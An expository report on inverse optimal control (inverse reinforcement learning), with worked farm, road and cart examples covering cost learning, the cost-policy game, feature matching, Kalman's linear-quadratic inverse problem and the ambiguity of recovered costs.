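# Learning cost functions from human demonstrations by inverse optimal control

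## What inverse optimal control tries to learn

Inverse optimal control is the problem of finding a cost function that explains observed behaviour. An expert, usually a person, performs a task. An algorithm then looks for costs to assign to actions so that the expert's way of doing the task has the lowest total cost, or close to it. Another system, the learner, can use those costs to decide how to act. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of the problem in 1964, and since about 2000 machine-learning researchers have used inverse optimal control to train robots and to predict where people will drive or walk.

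### A planner that lacks its costs

Given a map that assigns a numerical cost to each patch of ground, a computer can readily find the route with the lowest total cost. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of a draft textbook on adaptive control and reinforcement learning, describes how off-road robots use this kind of planning. Cameras and laser scanners feed a perception system, which estimates the colour, texture, slope and other features of each cell in a grid. A feature is a measured property that can be used to calculate a cost. Other software combines each cell's features into a single cost, which represents the difficulty of driving across the cell. The planner finds the path with the lowest total cost, the robot drives the first short part of it, and the process repeats with new sensor readings.

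The robot's behaviour depends entirely on the step that converts features to a number. The sensor data don't determine how many metres of tall grass are as bad as one metre of loose rock, so an engineer has to decide. According to the same chapter, the code for this step took more changes and engineering effort than any other in autonomous navigation. Each new sensor, refined feature or change in how the planner treated obstacles required more tuning and testing.

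Driving poses the same problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a congested motorway. A designer might add a point for every action that brings the speeds of the merging car and its neighbour closer together, and deduct a point for every action that moves them further apart. This reward ignores the distances to the cars ahead and behind, and a designer who adds terms for those must then weigh the terms against each other. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the difficulty of writing down such trade-offs as a reason to learn from a driver instead.

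Demonstrating a task is often easier than specifying its cost function. For example, Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an incomplete cost function can also do harm, because an optimiser may exploit the gap in ways the designer never intended.

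### States, actions, costs and Q-values

Suppose a delivery robot has to travel from a farm gate to a barn. It can follow a gravel track to a bend and then on to the barn. It can also enter a meadow and cross mud to reach the barn, but half of its attempts to cross the mud fail and leave it back in the meadow. From the meadow, it can also drive over grass to the bend.

| State | Action | Next state | Cost | Q-value |
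|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | Take the track (gravel) | Bend | 3 | 6 |
| Gate | Enter the meadow (grass) | Meadow | 2 | 7 |
| Bend | Drive on (gravel) | Barn | 3 | 3 |
| Meadow | Drive over to the bend (grass) | Bend | 2 | 5 |
| Meadow | Try the mud | Barn or meadow, half the time each | 4 | 6.5 |

A state describes everything about the situation that is relevant to what can happen next. On the farm, it is the robot's location. An action is a choice open to the robot in a state. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state, after each action. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. "Take the track at the gate, drive on at the bend, and head for the bend if ever in the meadow" is a complete policy. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs.

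A cost is a number charged for one action in one state, written c(s, a). Adding up the costs along a trajectory gives its total cost, which is 3 + 3 = 6 for the track. Where chance plays a part, the quantity to compare is the expected total cost of a policy π, the average over all the trajectories that the policy can produce:

J(π) = E( c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … )

Consider the policy of entering the meadow and then trying the mud until it works. If the first attempt succeeds, the trip costs 2 + 4 = 6, the same as the track. If the second succeeds, it costs 10, and if the third, 14. Two attempts are needed on average, so the expected total cost is 2 + 8 = 10. (Many authors also multiply later costs by a discount factor slightly below 1, so that distant costs count for less. The farm can do without one because the trip ends at the barn.)

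A Q-value is the total cost expected from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. It is the cost of the action plus the average Q-value of whatever comes next:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + E( Q(s′, a′) )

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy gives there. The robot incurs no further cost once it reaches the barn. The last column of the table assumes that, after its first action, the robot minimizes its total remaining cost. At the gate, entering the meadow has a lower immediate cost than taking the track (2 versus 3) but a higher Q-value (7 versus 6), so the track is the best choice. Q-values also depend on the policy the robot follows afterwards. If the robot would keep trying the mud until it succeeded, entering the meadow would have a Q-value of 10.

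This report uses costs, so lower is better. Most of the machine-learning literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed, so a cost of 3 is a reward of −3. Minimising total cost and maximising total reward give the same policies. Results originally stated in rewards are converted to costs here, so a rule to choose the action with the largest Q-value becomes a rule to choose the one with the smallest.

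### Optimal control, its inverse, and plain copying

Optimal control computes behaviour from the costs and the dynamics. In the farm example, it computes the track from the numbers in the cost column.

Inverse optimal control runs the other way. An expert drives the robot from the gate to the barn along the track, and the task is to find costs that make this the cheapest choice. Let g stand for the cost of a stretch of gravel, h for a stretch of grass and m for one attempt at the mud. The track costs 2g. Going through the meadow to the bend costs 2h + g, and going through the meadow and the mud costs h + 2m on average. The expert's choice is therefore optimal whenever

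2g ≤ 2h + g and 2g ≤ h + 2m.

The true values of 3, 2 and 4 pass both tests, but so do many others, including zero for everything. The early algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) address this ambiguity with rules of thumb that favour costs under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by as much as possible. Many later methods set up a game between a cost function and a policy.

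Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to copy the expert's action in each demonstrated state, without inferring a cost function. In the procedure Gammelli and colleagues describe, an engineer collects demonstrations, chooses a type of model, such as a neural network, and a loss that measures how far the model's actions are from the expert's, then adjusts the model to reduce that loss. Dean Pomerleau used this method in the late 1980s for ALVINN, a driving system. He recorded coarse camera images and steering angles while driving a vehicle, then trained a small network to predict the angle from the image. The method is simple and often effective, but small errors can compound as they lead the policy into states the expert never visited.

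*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the contrast as between how an expert acts and why. On the farm, cloning yields two rules, "at the gate, take the track" and "at the bend, drive on". No demonstration covers the meadow, so the clone's action there depends on how the fitted model happens to extrapolate.

### Planning where the expert never went

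A cost is useful mainly because a learner can plan with it in places the expert never visited. Suppose a tree falls across the track beyond the bend, and the only way round it is a gravel detour three stretches long. The clone drives past the bend and stops at the tree. A planner given the costs and the new layout computes a cost of 12 for the four stretches of gravel and 10 for the meadow and the mud, so it sends the robot through the mud, where the expert never drove.

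The change would have made Q-values wrong too. The old Q-value of 6 for taking the track depended on the road being open. The correct value is now 12, though a stretch of gravel still costs 3. *An Invitation to Imitation* therefore recommends learning costs and planning with them wherever possible, and learning values or policies directly only where planning takes too much computation. Ng and Russell made the same case for rewards, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

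For this to work, the costs must apply to features that keep their meaning from place to place. A cost for gravel can be reused on another farm, unlike a cost for "the bend". Many methods therefore write the cost as a weighted sum of features and learn only the weights. In a city example from Gammelli and colleagues, a learned preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs applies on any street, whereas copying an expert's right turn at one intersection doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. The learner also has to know the dynamics of the new place, or gather data about them. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this situation in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their motivating case has demonstrations from a closed test track and deployment on city streets, and they point out that errors then come from both the costs learned on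 the track and the data about the streets.

The argument is weaker if the demonstrations don't determine the costs, and they may not. If an algorithm had put the cost of a mud attempt at 7 instead of 4, the expert's original drive would still have been optimal. But after the tree falls, a robot using that value would take the detour, at a true cost of 12 instead of 10. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, make the general point that cost functions that explain the same behaviour equally well can require different behaviour elsewhere, and that methods that pick one of them arbitrarily often generalise badly. More varied demonstrations help. If the expert had driven again after the tree fell and chosen the mud, that drive would have ruled out the value of 7.

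Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much this matters. They generated small artificial environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, that shared one reward function but differed in their dynamics. They gave each method 100 trajectories from a simulated expert, then recorded how far its behaviour fell short of the best possible in the worst of 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of training set. In the "uniform" sets, costs learned in one environment carried over poorly to all the others, while in the "arbitrary" sets, they carried over well between some pairs of environments and badly between others.

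| What the method learned, and from where | Shortfall, uniform sets (×100) | Shortfall, arbitrary sets (×100) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs, environments picked for what they would reveal | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Costs, ten environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Costs, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Cloned policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Single robust policy, varied environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

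Costs learned in a single environment did worse than the clone, even though the method using them could replan in each new environment and the clone could not. In the uniform sets, a policy that imitated experts across varied environments achieved most of the gain without a transferable cost function, so much of that gain came from variety. Costs had the clearest advantage when the learner could choose where the expert would demonstrate. The environments were tiny and the expert fitted the algorithm's assumptions exactly, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold for real robots, but the theory predicts the failure with one environment. Costs generalise better than policies if the demonstrations have determined the costs that matter in the new environment.

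### Two names for one problem

Inverse optimal control is also called inverse reinforcement learning, which is now the more common name in machine learning. *An Invitation to Imitation* uses the older name because its methods assume a known system and an unknown cost, which makes the problem the inverse of optimal control. The newer name is somewhat misleading because reinforcement learning studies how a system can learn good behaviour by trial and error when it does not know the dynamics in advance. The older name also keeps the link to Kalman's work.

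Papers differ in how they use the terms "inverse optimal control" and "inverse reinforcement learning". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Marketing* (2017) uses the first when the dynamics are known and the second when only samples of them are available. It also notes that economists, who have long estimated the cost or reward function from consumers' choices, call it an inter-temporal utility function. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat the two terms as synonyms, as do Gammelli and colleagues. Arora and Doshi use "inverse optimal control" for learning a map from states to actions, which is a policy rather than a cost function. This report follows Levine and Koltun's broader usage.

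### The link to AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people want. People have as much trouble writing down what they want as engineers have writing down the cost of terrain, but their behavior is evidence of what they want, and inverse optimal control formalizes how to use that evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on this idea to define the alignment problem as a cooperative game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines the payoff of both, but the robot does not initially know that function.

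## The game between a cost function and a policy, on three roads

A choice between three roads can be solved by hand and illustrates most of the ideas behind modern inverse optimal control. Suppose a driver, the expert, can take any of three roads to work. Each road has two features, its travel time in minutes and a danger score.

| Road | Minutes | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
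| C | 20 | 0 |

The expert takes road B. The cost of a road is a weighted sum of its features, and we want to find weights that explain the expert's choice. The weights cannot be negative, since the expert does not want a longer or more dangerous trip, and they add up to 1. With weights of (0.5, 0.5) on minutes and danger, the roads cost 6.5, 7.5 and 10.

### Why a low cost for the expert is not enough

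Choosing the weights that minimize the cost of B can make another road cost even less. B costs 14 times the weight on minutes plus 1 times the weight on danger, so its lowest possible cost is 1, at weights of (0, 1). C has no danger, so it costs 0 under these weights, and a learner that planned with them would spend 20 minutes on C every morning.

The result is worse if the weights need not add up to 1, because under weights of (0, 0) every road has a cost of 0. B is optimal, but so are A and C, and the learner has no reason to prefer any of them. Any cost function that assigns the same cost to everything has this flaw. Swamy, Wang and colleagues (2025) use it in a university lecture, *Imitation Learning as Game-Solving*, to explain why people call the inverse problem ill-posed. Chen, Monfort and colleagues, in *Adversarial Inverse Optimal Control for General Imitation Learning Losses and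 Embodiment Transfer*, add that noisy demonstrations may leave only such degenerate solutions. For example, if the driver took A on Monday and C on Tuesday, (0, 0) would be the only non-negative weights that made both choices optimal.

### Three rounds

The remedy is to judge the weights by the learner's cost minus the expert's cost. The cost player picks weights to make this difference large, and the learner picks a road to make it small. A constant cost no longer helps the cost player, because it is the same for the learner and the expert, so the difference is zero.

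The cost player can find which way to move the weights by subtracting the expert's features from the learner's. Raising the weight on features where the learner has more than the expert, and lowering it where the learner has less, widens the difference between the learner's cost and the expert's. Kakade and Sun, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the same update for tasks with many steps, with average features instead of the features of a single road.

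| Round | Weights (minutes, danger) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Learner takes | Update direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10 | A | (−4, +2) |
| 2 | (0.1, 0.9) | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | C | (+6, −1) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.7) | 5.1 | 4.9 | 6.0 | B | (0, 0) |

In round 1 the learner takes A, which is 4 minutes shorter than B but has 2 more points of danger. The cost player therefore shifts weight from minutes to danger. It shifts too much, so in round 2 the safest road, C, has the lowest cost and the learner takes it. C takes 6 minutes longer than B, so the cost player shifts some of the weight back to minutes. In round 3 the learner takes B, the same road as the demonstrator, so no change in the weights can make their costs differ.

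The update gives only a direction, so the cost player must also choose a step size. To keep the sum of the weights at 1, the cost player first subtracts the average of the update's two entries from each entry, which turns (−4, +2) into (−3, +3). A step size of about 0.13 then moves each weight by 0.4. After round 2, the direction becomes (+3.5, −3.5), and a smaller step size of about 0.06 moves each weight by 0.2.

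The final weights explain the driver's choice, but they may not be the driver's own, because any weight on danger between 2/3 and 6/7 gives road B the lowest cost.

### The general game

For a task with T steps, the game is

min over π in Π, max over c in F, of J(π, c) − J(πᴱ, c).

The learner chooses its policy π from a set Π, and the expert's policy is πᴱ. The cost player chooses the cost function c from a class F. J(π, c) is the expected total cost of π over the T steps under c.

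For the three roads, T is 1, Π contains the three roads, and F contains every pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

The learner is meant to reduce the imitation gap, J(π, c*) − J(πᴱ, c*), where c* is the true cost function. Because c* is unknown, the learner can't do this directly, so it reduces the largest gap that any cost function in F can produce. If Π includes the expert's policy, copying that policy always brings this largest gap to zero.

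By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, it does not matter which side commits first, as long as the learner may choose among policies at random and F is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members. On the three roads, there is no gap under any weights if the learner commits to B, and the learner can do no better than B if the cost player commits to (0.3, 0.7).

### A bound on the imitation gap

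Suppose the learner ends up with a policy π̂ whose worst gap per step is at most ε. In symbols,

( J(π̂, c) − J(πᴱ, c) ) / T ≤ ε for every c in F.

If the true cost c* belongs to F, the inequality holds for c* too. Multiplying both sides by T gives

J(π̂, c*) − J(πᴱ, c*) ≤ εT.

This completes the proof, which Swamy and colleagues introduce as the simplest in their course. The learner does not have to find c* or even come close to it.

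Suppose a learner takes B on nine days out of ten and A on the tenth. On average, its trip is 0.4 minutes shorter than the expert's and 0.2 higher in danger. The worst weights for the learner are (0, 1), so ε is 0.2, and over 50 trips its imitation gap is at most 10. If the driver's true weights are (0.25, 0.75), the actual gap is 2.5. The bound is loose here because it must hold for every driver whose weights are in the class.

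The gap grows in proportion to T, which is a better guarantee than behavioural cloning has. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) proves that the imitation gap of a cloned policy can grow with the square of T. The 2025 lecture gives an example with two policies that leave the expert's state by mistake with probability ε at each step. The first returns immediately and the second never returns. If ε is 0.01, the task lasts 100 steps and each step away from the expert's state has a cost of 1, the first policy's total cost is about 1 and the second's is about 37. Cloning compares actions only in states the expert visited, so it scores the two policies equally. The game adds up costs along the learner's own trajectories, so it scores the second policy as worse.

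The bound is only useful if the learner can make ε small. Suppose a low bridge on B blocks the learner's van. The learner's best strategy in the game is then to take A with probability 7/13 and C with probability 6/13, which leaves it 0.62 worse than the expert under any weights. If the driver's true weights are (0.25, 0.75), taking A every day would leave it only 0.5 worse. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, from Paul Christiano's writing on AI control, describes a more serious version in a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The cost player may use stars to distinguish the human from the learner, and the learner may then chase stars and score very few points, even though it could have matched the human's score by other means.

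### Which cost functions to allow

The class F needs a limit on the size of the costs. If the learner takes A, weights of (0, 1) produce a gap of 2, and weights of (0, 10) produce a gap of 20. Without a limit, the worst gap is infinite whenever any weights favour the expert. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* warns that the cost update for a fixed policy will diverge for this reason, and recommends restricting each step. It is a later chapter of *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, the draft textbook that contains *An Invitation to Imitation*.

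Limiting the scale does not change which road has the lowest cost, since multiplying every cost by ten keeps the roads in the same order. But it sets the units of the guarantee, so if the driver's true costs are ten times those given by a cost function in F, the imitation gap can be as large as 10εT.

A harder problem arises when the class F omits something the expert cares about, though small omissions do limited damage. If some cost function in F is within δ of the true cost at every step, its totals for the learner and the expert can each be off by at most δT, so the bound becomes εT + 2δT. Abbeel and Ng likewise found that performance degrades gradually as the true reward gets further from what the features can express.

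Omitting a large cost from the features can make the algorithm's results misleading. Suppose a fourth road, D, takes 13 minutes, has a danger score of 0.5, and has a toll that the driver counts as a cost of 5. The features don't record tolls. The driver avoids D and takes B, but D is better than B on both recorded features, so the learner prefers D to B under any weights. The worst gap the algorithm computes is below zero, even though the learner is at least 4 worse off than the expert on every trip.

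The designer therefore has to know what might matter, but not how much. For driving, the list in Swamy and colleagues' lecture includes the distances to the nearest car and the nearest person, and the speed relative to the limit. Writing such a list is much easier than deciding how many centimetres of clearance are worth five minutes.

### How the two sides should play

If each side gave its best reply to the other's last move on the original three roads, the learner would alternate between A and C forever and never try B. Against A, the cost player's best weights are (0, 1), which give C zero cost. Against C, its best weights are (1, 0), which give A the lowest cost. Christiano's post warns of such loops.

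Using a no-regret method on at least one side solves this problem. A player's regret is how much worse it did than if it had made the same choice in every round, using the choice that was best in hindsight, against the same moves by the opponent. *Algorithmic Foundations of Interactive Learning* (Wu, Bagnell and Swamy, 2025) defines a method as no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the opponent does.

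The cost player in the loop fails this test. It scores −1 when it plays (0, 1) and the learner takes C, and −4 when it plays (1, 0) and the learner takes A, for an average of −2.5. If it had played (1, 0) in every round against the same roads, it would have scored +6 against C and −4 against A, for an average of +1. Its regret therefore stays at 3.5 per round.

Wu and colleagues show that a player who remembers the whole history and always picks whatever would have worked best so far can still lose round after round, because an opponent can exploit how readily it switches. No-regret methods change their choices more gradually. A common one for the cost player moves the weights a short distance in the update direction, with steps that shrink over time.

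A short argument shows why this solves the game when the learner replans fully in each round. The learner's policy in round k, π_k, is optimal for that round's cost function, so it costs no more than the expert's policy. The cost player's score is therefore never above zero. By the definition of regret, no fixed cost function could have beaten the cost player's average score by more than its average regret. If R is its total regret after K rounds, then for every c in F,

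average over k of ( J(π_k, c) − J(πᴱ, c) ) ≤ R / K.

A learner that picks one of its K policies at random before each trip therefore has a worst gap of at most R / K, which shrinks to zero as K grows. The same arithmetic applies to the loop, where an even mix of A and C takes 15 minutes with a danger of 1.5. The worst gap of this mix is 1, which is the cost player's average score of −2.5 plus its regret of 3.5.

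The average matters because a learner that replans fully can jump from one road to another after a tiny change in the weights, so its latest policy may be poor. In the three-round example, the last policy happens to be right. If the learner kept taking B until round 20, the average trip over all 20 rounds would still take 0.1 minutes longer than a trip on B, because of the early trips on A and C. Swamy and colleagues (2021) note that such an average can be inconvenient to use, and recommend adding a reward for entropy, a measure of randomness, which yields a single policy.

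Replanning can also take a lot of computation. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a tree in which every action leads to a new branch. With three actions and ten steps, there are 59,049 possible paths, and the learner may have to search them all in every round. A clone that only copies the expert's action at each of the ten points on the expert's path has 30 options to consider.

Alternatively, both sides can take small steps instead of solving their problems completely. The learner improves its policy a little under the current costs, and the cost player adjusts the costs a little. The learner then has regret of its own, which adds to the bound. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a matching result for the average of the cost functions. The error of this average is at most the two players' total regret divided by the number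 of rounds. For common methods, the regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. The proofs they cite for small policy steps cover problems with a finite table of states and problems with a linear structure. Most methods with neural networks on both sides also take small steps, but these proofs do not cover them.

### Matching the expert's averages

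Abbeel and Ng arrived at this kind of game in 2004 by giving up on finding the true reward. If costs are weighted sums of features, the total cost of a policy depends only on its feature totals. Let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature along a trajectory, with later steps discounted. Then J(π, c) = w · μ(π), where w holds the weights, and a policy that matches the expert's totals has the same cost as the expert under any weights. A near match is almost as good:

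| w · μ(π) − w · μ(πᴱ) | ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ(πᴱ)‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If the weights have length at most 1 and the feature totals are within ε of each other, the costs are within ε too.

The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every earlier policy by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most ε.

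With the weights of the road example, the algorithm needs three policies if it starts with A. The weights (0, 1) make B cost 2 less than A, and the best road under them is C. The cost player now has to find weights that make B cost less than both A and C. The best are (3/13, 10/13), under which B costs 4 and the other two roads cost 4.62 each. The learner switches to B, the margin falls to zero and the algorithm stops. Because the cost player considers all earlier policies at once, the algorithm avoids the loop.

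Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous. They ran the algorithm for 30 rounds on each style, then picked a policy by inspection. The table gives the share of time spent in collision and in the right lane, along with the cost that the chosen policy's weights put on collisions.

| Style | In collision, expert | In collision, learner | Right lane, expert | Right lane, learner | Cost of collision |
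|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.4% | +0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% | −0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% | +0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% | −0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.009 |

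The learner approximately reproduced each style. The weights mostly make sense too, since they penalize collisions in the careful styles and reward them in the reckless ones. In the last row, however, they slightly reward collisions, although that driver was indifferent to other cars. The theory concerns only the policy's performance, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the weights.

The algorithm has to estimate only the expert's feature totals, so the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In a separate test on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 features, it came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, while several methods that copied actions needed far more. More demonstrations bring diminishing returns. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, the part of the performance gap that comes from limited data shrinks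 with the square root of the number of demonstrations.

A learner can match the expert's averages without behaving like the expert. If road D loses its toll, a learner that takes A a quarter of the time, C a quarter of the time and D half the time averages 14 minutes and a danger of 1, the same as B, without ever driving on B. Its cost equals the expert's under any weights on these features. Chen and colleagues report that switching between extreme policies in this way often imitates the expert poorly in practice.

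### Doing better than the expert

Another drawback of matching is that a learner that matches a poor driver will drive poorly. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, published three years after Abbeel and Ng's paper, Syed and Schapire pointed out that the earlier guarantee holds in both directions, so the learner does neither much better nor much worse than the expert. They wrote the problem explicitly as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. For the four roads, now without the toll, each entry in the game's table is the learner's feature minus the expert's.

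| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −4 | 0 | +6 | −1 |
| Danger | +2 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The learner picks a column or a random mix of columns, and the cost player spreads its weight over the rows. If the learner picks D, both entries are negative, so the cost player's best choice is to put all its weight on danger, for a score of −0.5. The learner therefore beats the expert by at least 0.5 whatever the true weights are. This holds because the weights can't be negative, which means the designer has already specified that extra minutes and extra danger are bad.

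If the designer doesn't know the signs, the advantage disappears. Syed and Schapire show this by adding a negated copy of every feature and one feature that is always zero. The cost player can then penalize the learner for saving time. Against D, the cost player would put all its weight on negated minutes and score +1. The learner's only safe option is to match B's averages exactly. Syed and Schapire suggest including both versions of a feature only when its sign is uncertain.

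They solve the game with multiplicative weights. The cost player starts with equal weights. After each round it multiplies each weight by a factor that is larger when the learner does worse than the expert on that feature, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. On the original three roads, if the factor is the exponential of 0.2 times the difference between the learner and the expert, one update after the learner takes A moves the weights from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.23, 0.77), which make B the cheapest road. The learner replans fully each round, and the final policy follows the policy from one round, picked at random. For k features, the number of rounds needed grows with log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's analysis.

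Syed and Schapire compared the two algorithms in their own driving simulator. Its features marked speed as good, and collisions and leaving the road as bad.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert, indifferent to collisions | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
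| Bad expert, slow and trying to crash | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Abbeel and Ng's algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Syed and Schapire's algorithm, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

After watching the fast expert, the learner halved the collisions but did not slow down. If it had slowed down, the cost player could have put all the weight on speed and made the learner look worse than the expert. The bad expert set no such standard for speed, and after watching it the learner had no collisions.

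The last two rows of the table are identical. With the bad expert, the learner drove well because of what the designers had built into the features, and the demonstration made no difference to these measurements. That is good when the expert is incompetent and the features are complete. But when D had a toll, the same reasoning led the learner to take D confidently and dismiss the driver's choice of B, which was the only evidence that the features were missing something.

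## Kalman's linear controller and the costs that behaviour cannot tell apart

The weights at which the road game stopped explain why the driver takes B, but many others do so equally well. Inverse optimal control has had this difficulty from the start. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) asked for all the cost functions that make a given controller optimal. There may be none or infinitely many. He studied linear controllers, which multiply the measured state by fixed numbers to get the control, and quadratic costs, which are built from squares and products.

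### A cart and two prices

Suppose a cart is x metres from its mark. At each step a controller moves it by u metres, so its next position is x′ = x + u. Each step costs

q x² + r u²,

where q ≥ 0 is the price of being away from the mark and r > 0 is the price of moving. To find the best controller, let P x² be the lowest total cost from position x onwards. The controller has to minimise q x² + r u² + P (x + u)², and setting the derivative to zero gives

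u = −K x, with K = P / (r + P).

Substituting this back into the total gives P² = q (r + P). If q is 1 and r is 2, then P is 2 and K is 0.5, so the best controller halves the distance at every step. If q is 10 and r is 20, then P is 20 and K is still 0.5. Someone who sees only u = −0.5x can work out that q is half of r, but not whether the weights are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20.

The controller u = −1.5x is also stable. It takes the cart from 1 metre to −0.5, then to 0.25, and so on towards the mark. But no cost of this form makes it optimal, because P / (r + P) is always less than 1. From any position, the controller u = −0.5x brings the cart equally close to the mark in one step without crossing it, and its movement cost is one ninth as large.

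Kalman's own test applies to continuous-time systems with a single control. He proved that a stable controller is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when its return difference has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference is a signal injected into the feedback loop minus what comes back after one trip round it. If u sets the cart's velocity and the controller is u = −kx with k > 0, the absolute value at frequency ω is √(1 + k²/ω²), which is always above 1. Every stable controller of the continuous cart is therefore optimal for a cost with q/r = k². The counterexample needs discrete time steps, because the continuous cart cannot jump over its mark. A 1977 letter, *Inverse optimal control problem for linear discrete-time systems*, gives a criterion for discrete-time systems and discusses how they differ from continuous ones.

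### Adding a cross term

The overshooting controller becomes optimal if the cost may also contain the product of x and u. Take 4.5x² + 4xu + u², which equals (u + 2x)² + 0.5x². If the remaining cost after each step is the square of the cart's new position, the controller has to minimise

(u + 2x)² + 0.5x² + (x + u)².

The minimum is at u = −1.5x and has the value x², which agrees with the assumption about the remaining cost.

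Kreindler and Jameson (1972) proved that every linear system whose feedback has no memory is optimal for some quadratic cost with a cross term. For the cart, the cost (u + 1.5x)² is zero when the cart follows the observed controller, u = −1.5x, and positive otherwise. Similarly, the cost (u − 0.5x)² makes u = 0.5x optimal, although that controller drives the cart further from its mark at every step.

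So once the class of costs includes cross terms, we learn nothing about a controller from finding that it is optimal for one of them. The weights are also less certain. The controller u = −0.5x fixes q at half of r if cross terms are excluded, but if they are allowed, (u + 0.5x)² and infinitely many other costs explain it too. The class F in the road game involves the same trade-off. A larger class is more likely to contain the true cost, as the bound on the imitation gap requires, but it also contains more false costs that fit the behaviour.

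### What a perfect expert leaves open

Even an expert who always acts optimally, watched for as long as anyone likes, leaves several things about the cost undetermined.

The most basic ambiguity is whether there is any cost at all. Zero costs fit any choice of road, and they satisfy all the linear inequalities that Ng and Russell used to express the optimality of a policy. Any constant cost also satisfies them if the task goes on forever with discounting. But when behaviour can end the task early, adding a constant to every cost can change which behaviour is optimal. On the farm in the first section, subtracting 2 from every cost would reduce the total for the track from 6 to 2 and the total for the longer way through the meadow and the bend from 7 to 1, so the robot would change its route.

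We also can't recover the scale of the cost function from behaviour, as the cart's prices show. The convention of making the weights on the three roads add up to 1 hides this, but we still can't tell whether a minute costs the driver ten cents or ten dollars.

Potential shaping is harder to spot. It adds a number that depends on the state the robot leaves and subtracts one that depends on the state it enters:

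c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E( Φ(s′) )

Here Φ, called the potential, is any function of the state, and γ is the discount factor, which is 1 in the farm example. The added terms cancel along a route, except for the potential at the start. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping does not change which policies are optimal. The table gives two shaped versions of the farm's costs, with the potential at the barn set to zero.

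| | True cost | Prepaid | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: take the track (gravel) | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Gate: enter the meadow (grass) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Bend: drive on (gravel) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Meadow: drive over to the bend (grass) | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Meadow: try the mud | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| **Total by the track** | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Total by the meadow and the bend** | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| **Expected total by the meadow and the mud** | 10 | 10 | 6 |

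The prepaid costs add the cost of the last stretch of gravel when the robot arrives at the bend, and add nothing when it drives that stretch, so the totals stay the same. The lowered costs reduce the total for every route from the gate by 4. In both versions the robot makes the same choices as before, wherever it starts.

Shaping also accounts for the cart's cross terms. The potential Φ(x) = −x² turns 0.5x² + u², a cost with a clear meaning, into 2(u + 0.5x)², which only rewards copying the controller u = −0.5x.

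Behaviour also barely constrains the costs of states the expert never visits. A perfect expert on the farm never enters the meadow. The track remains optimal as long as the lowest-cost route onward from the meadow costs at least 4, so grass and mud inside the meadow can have almost any cost.

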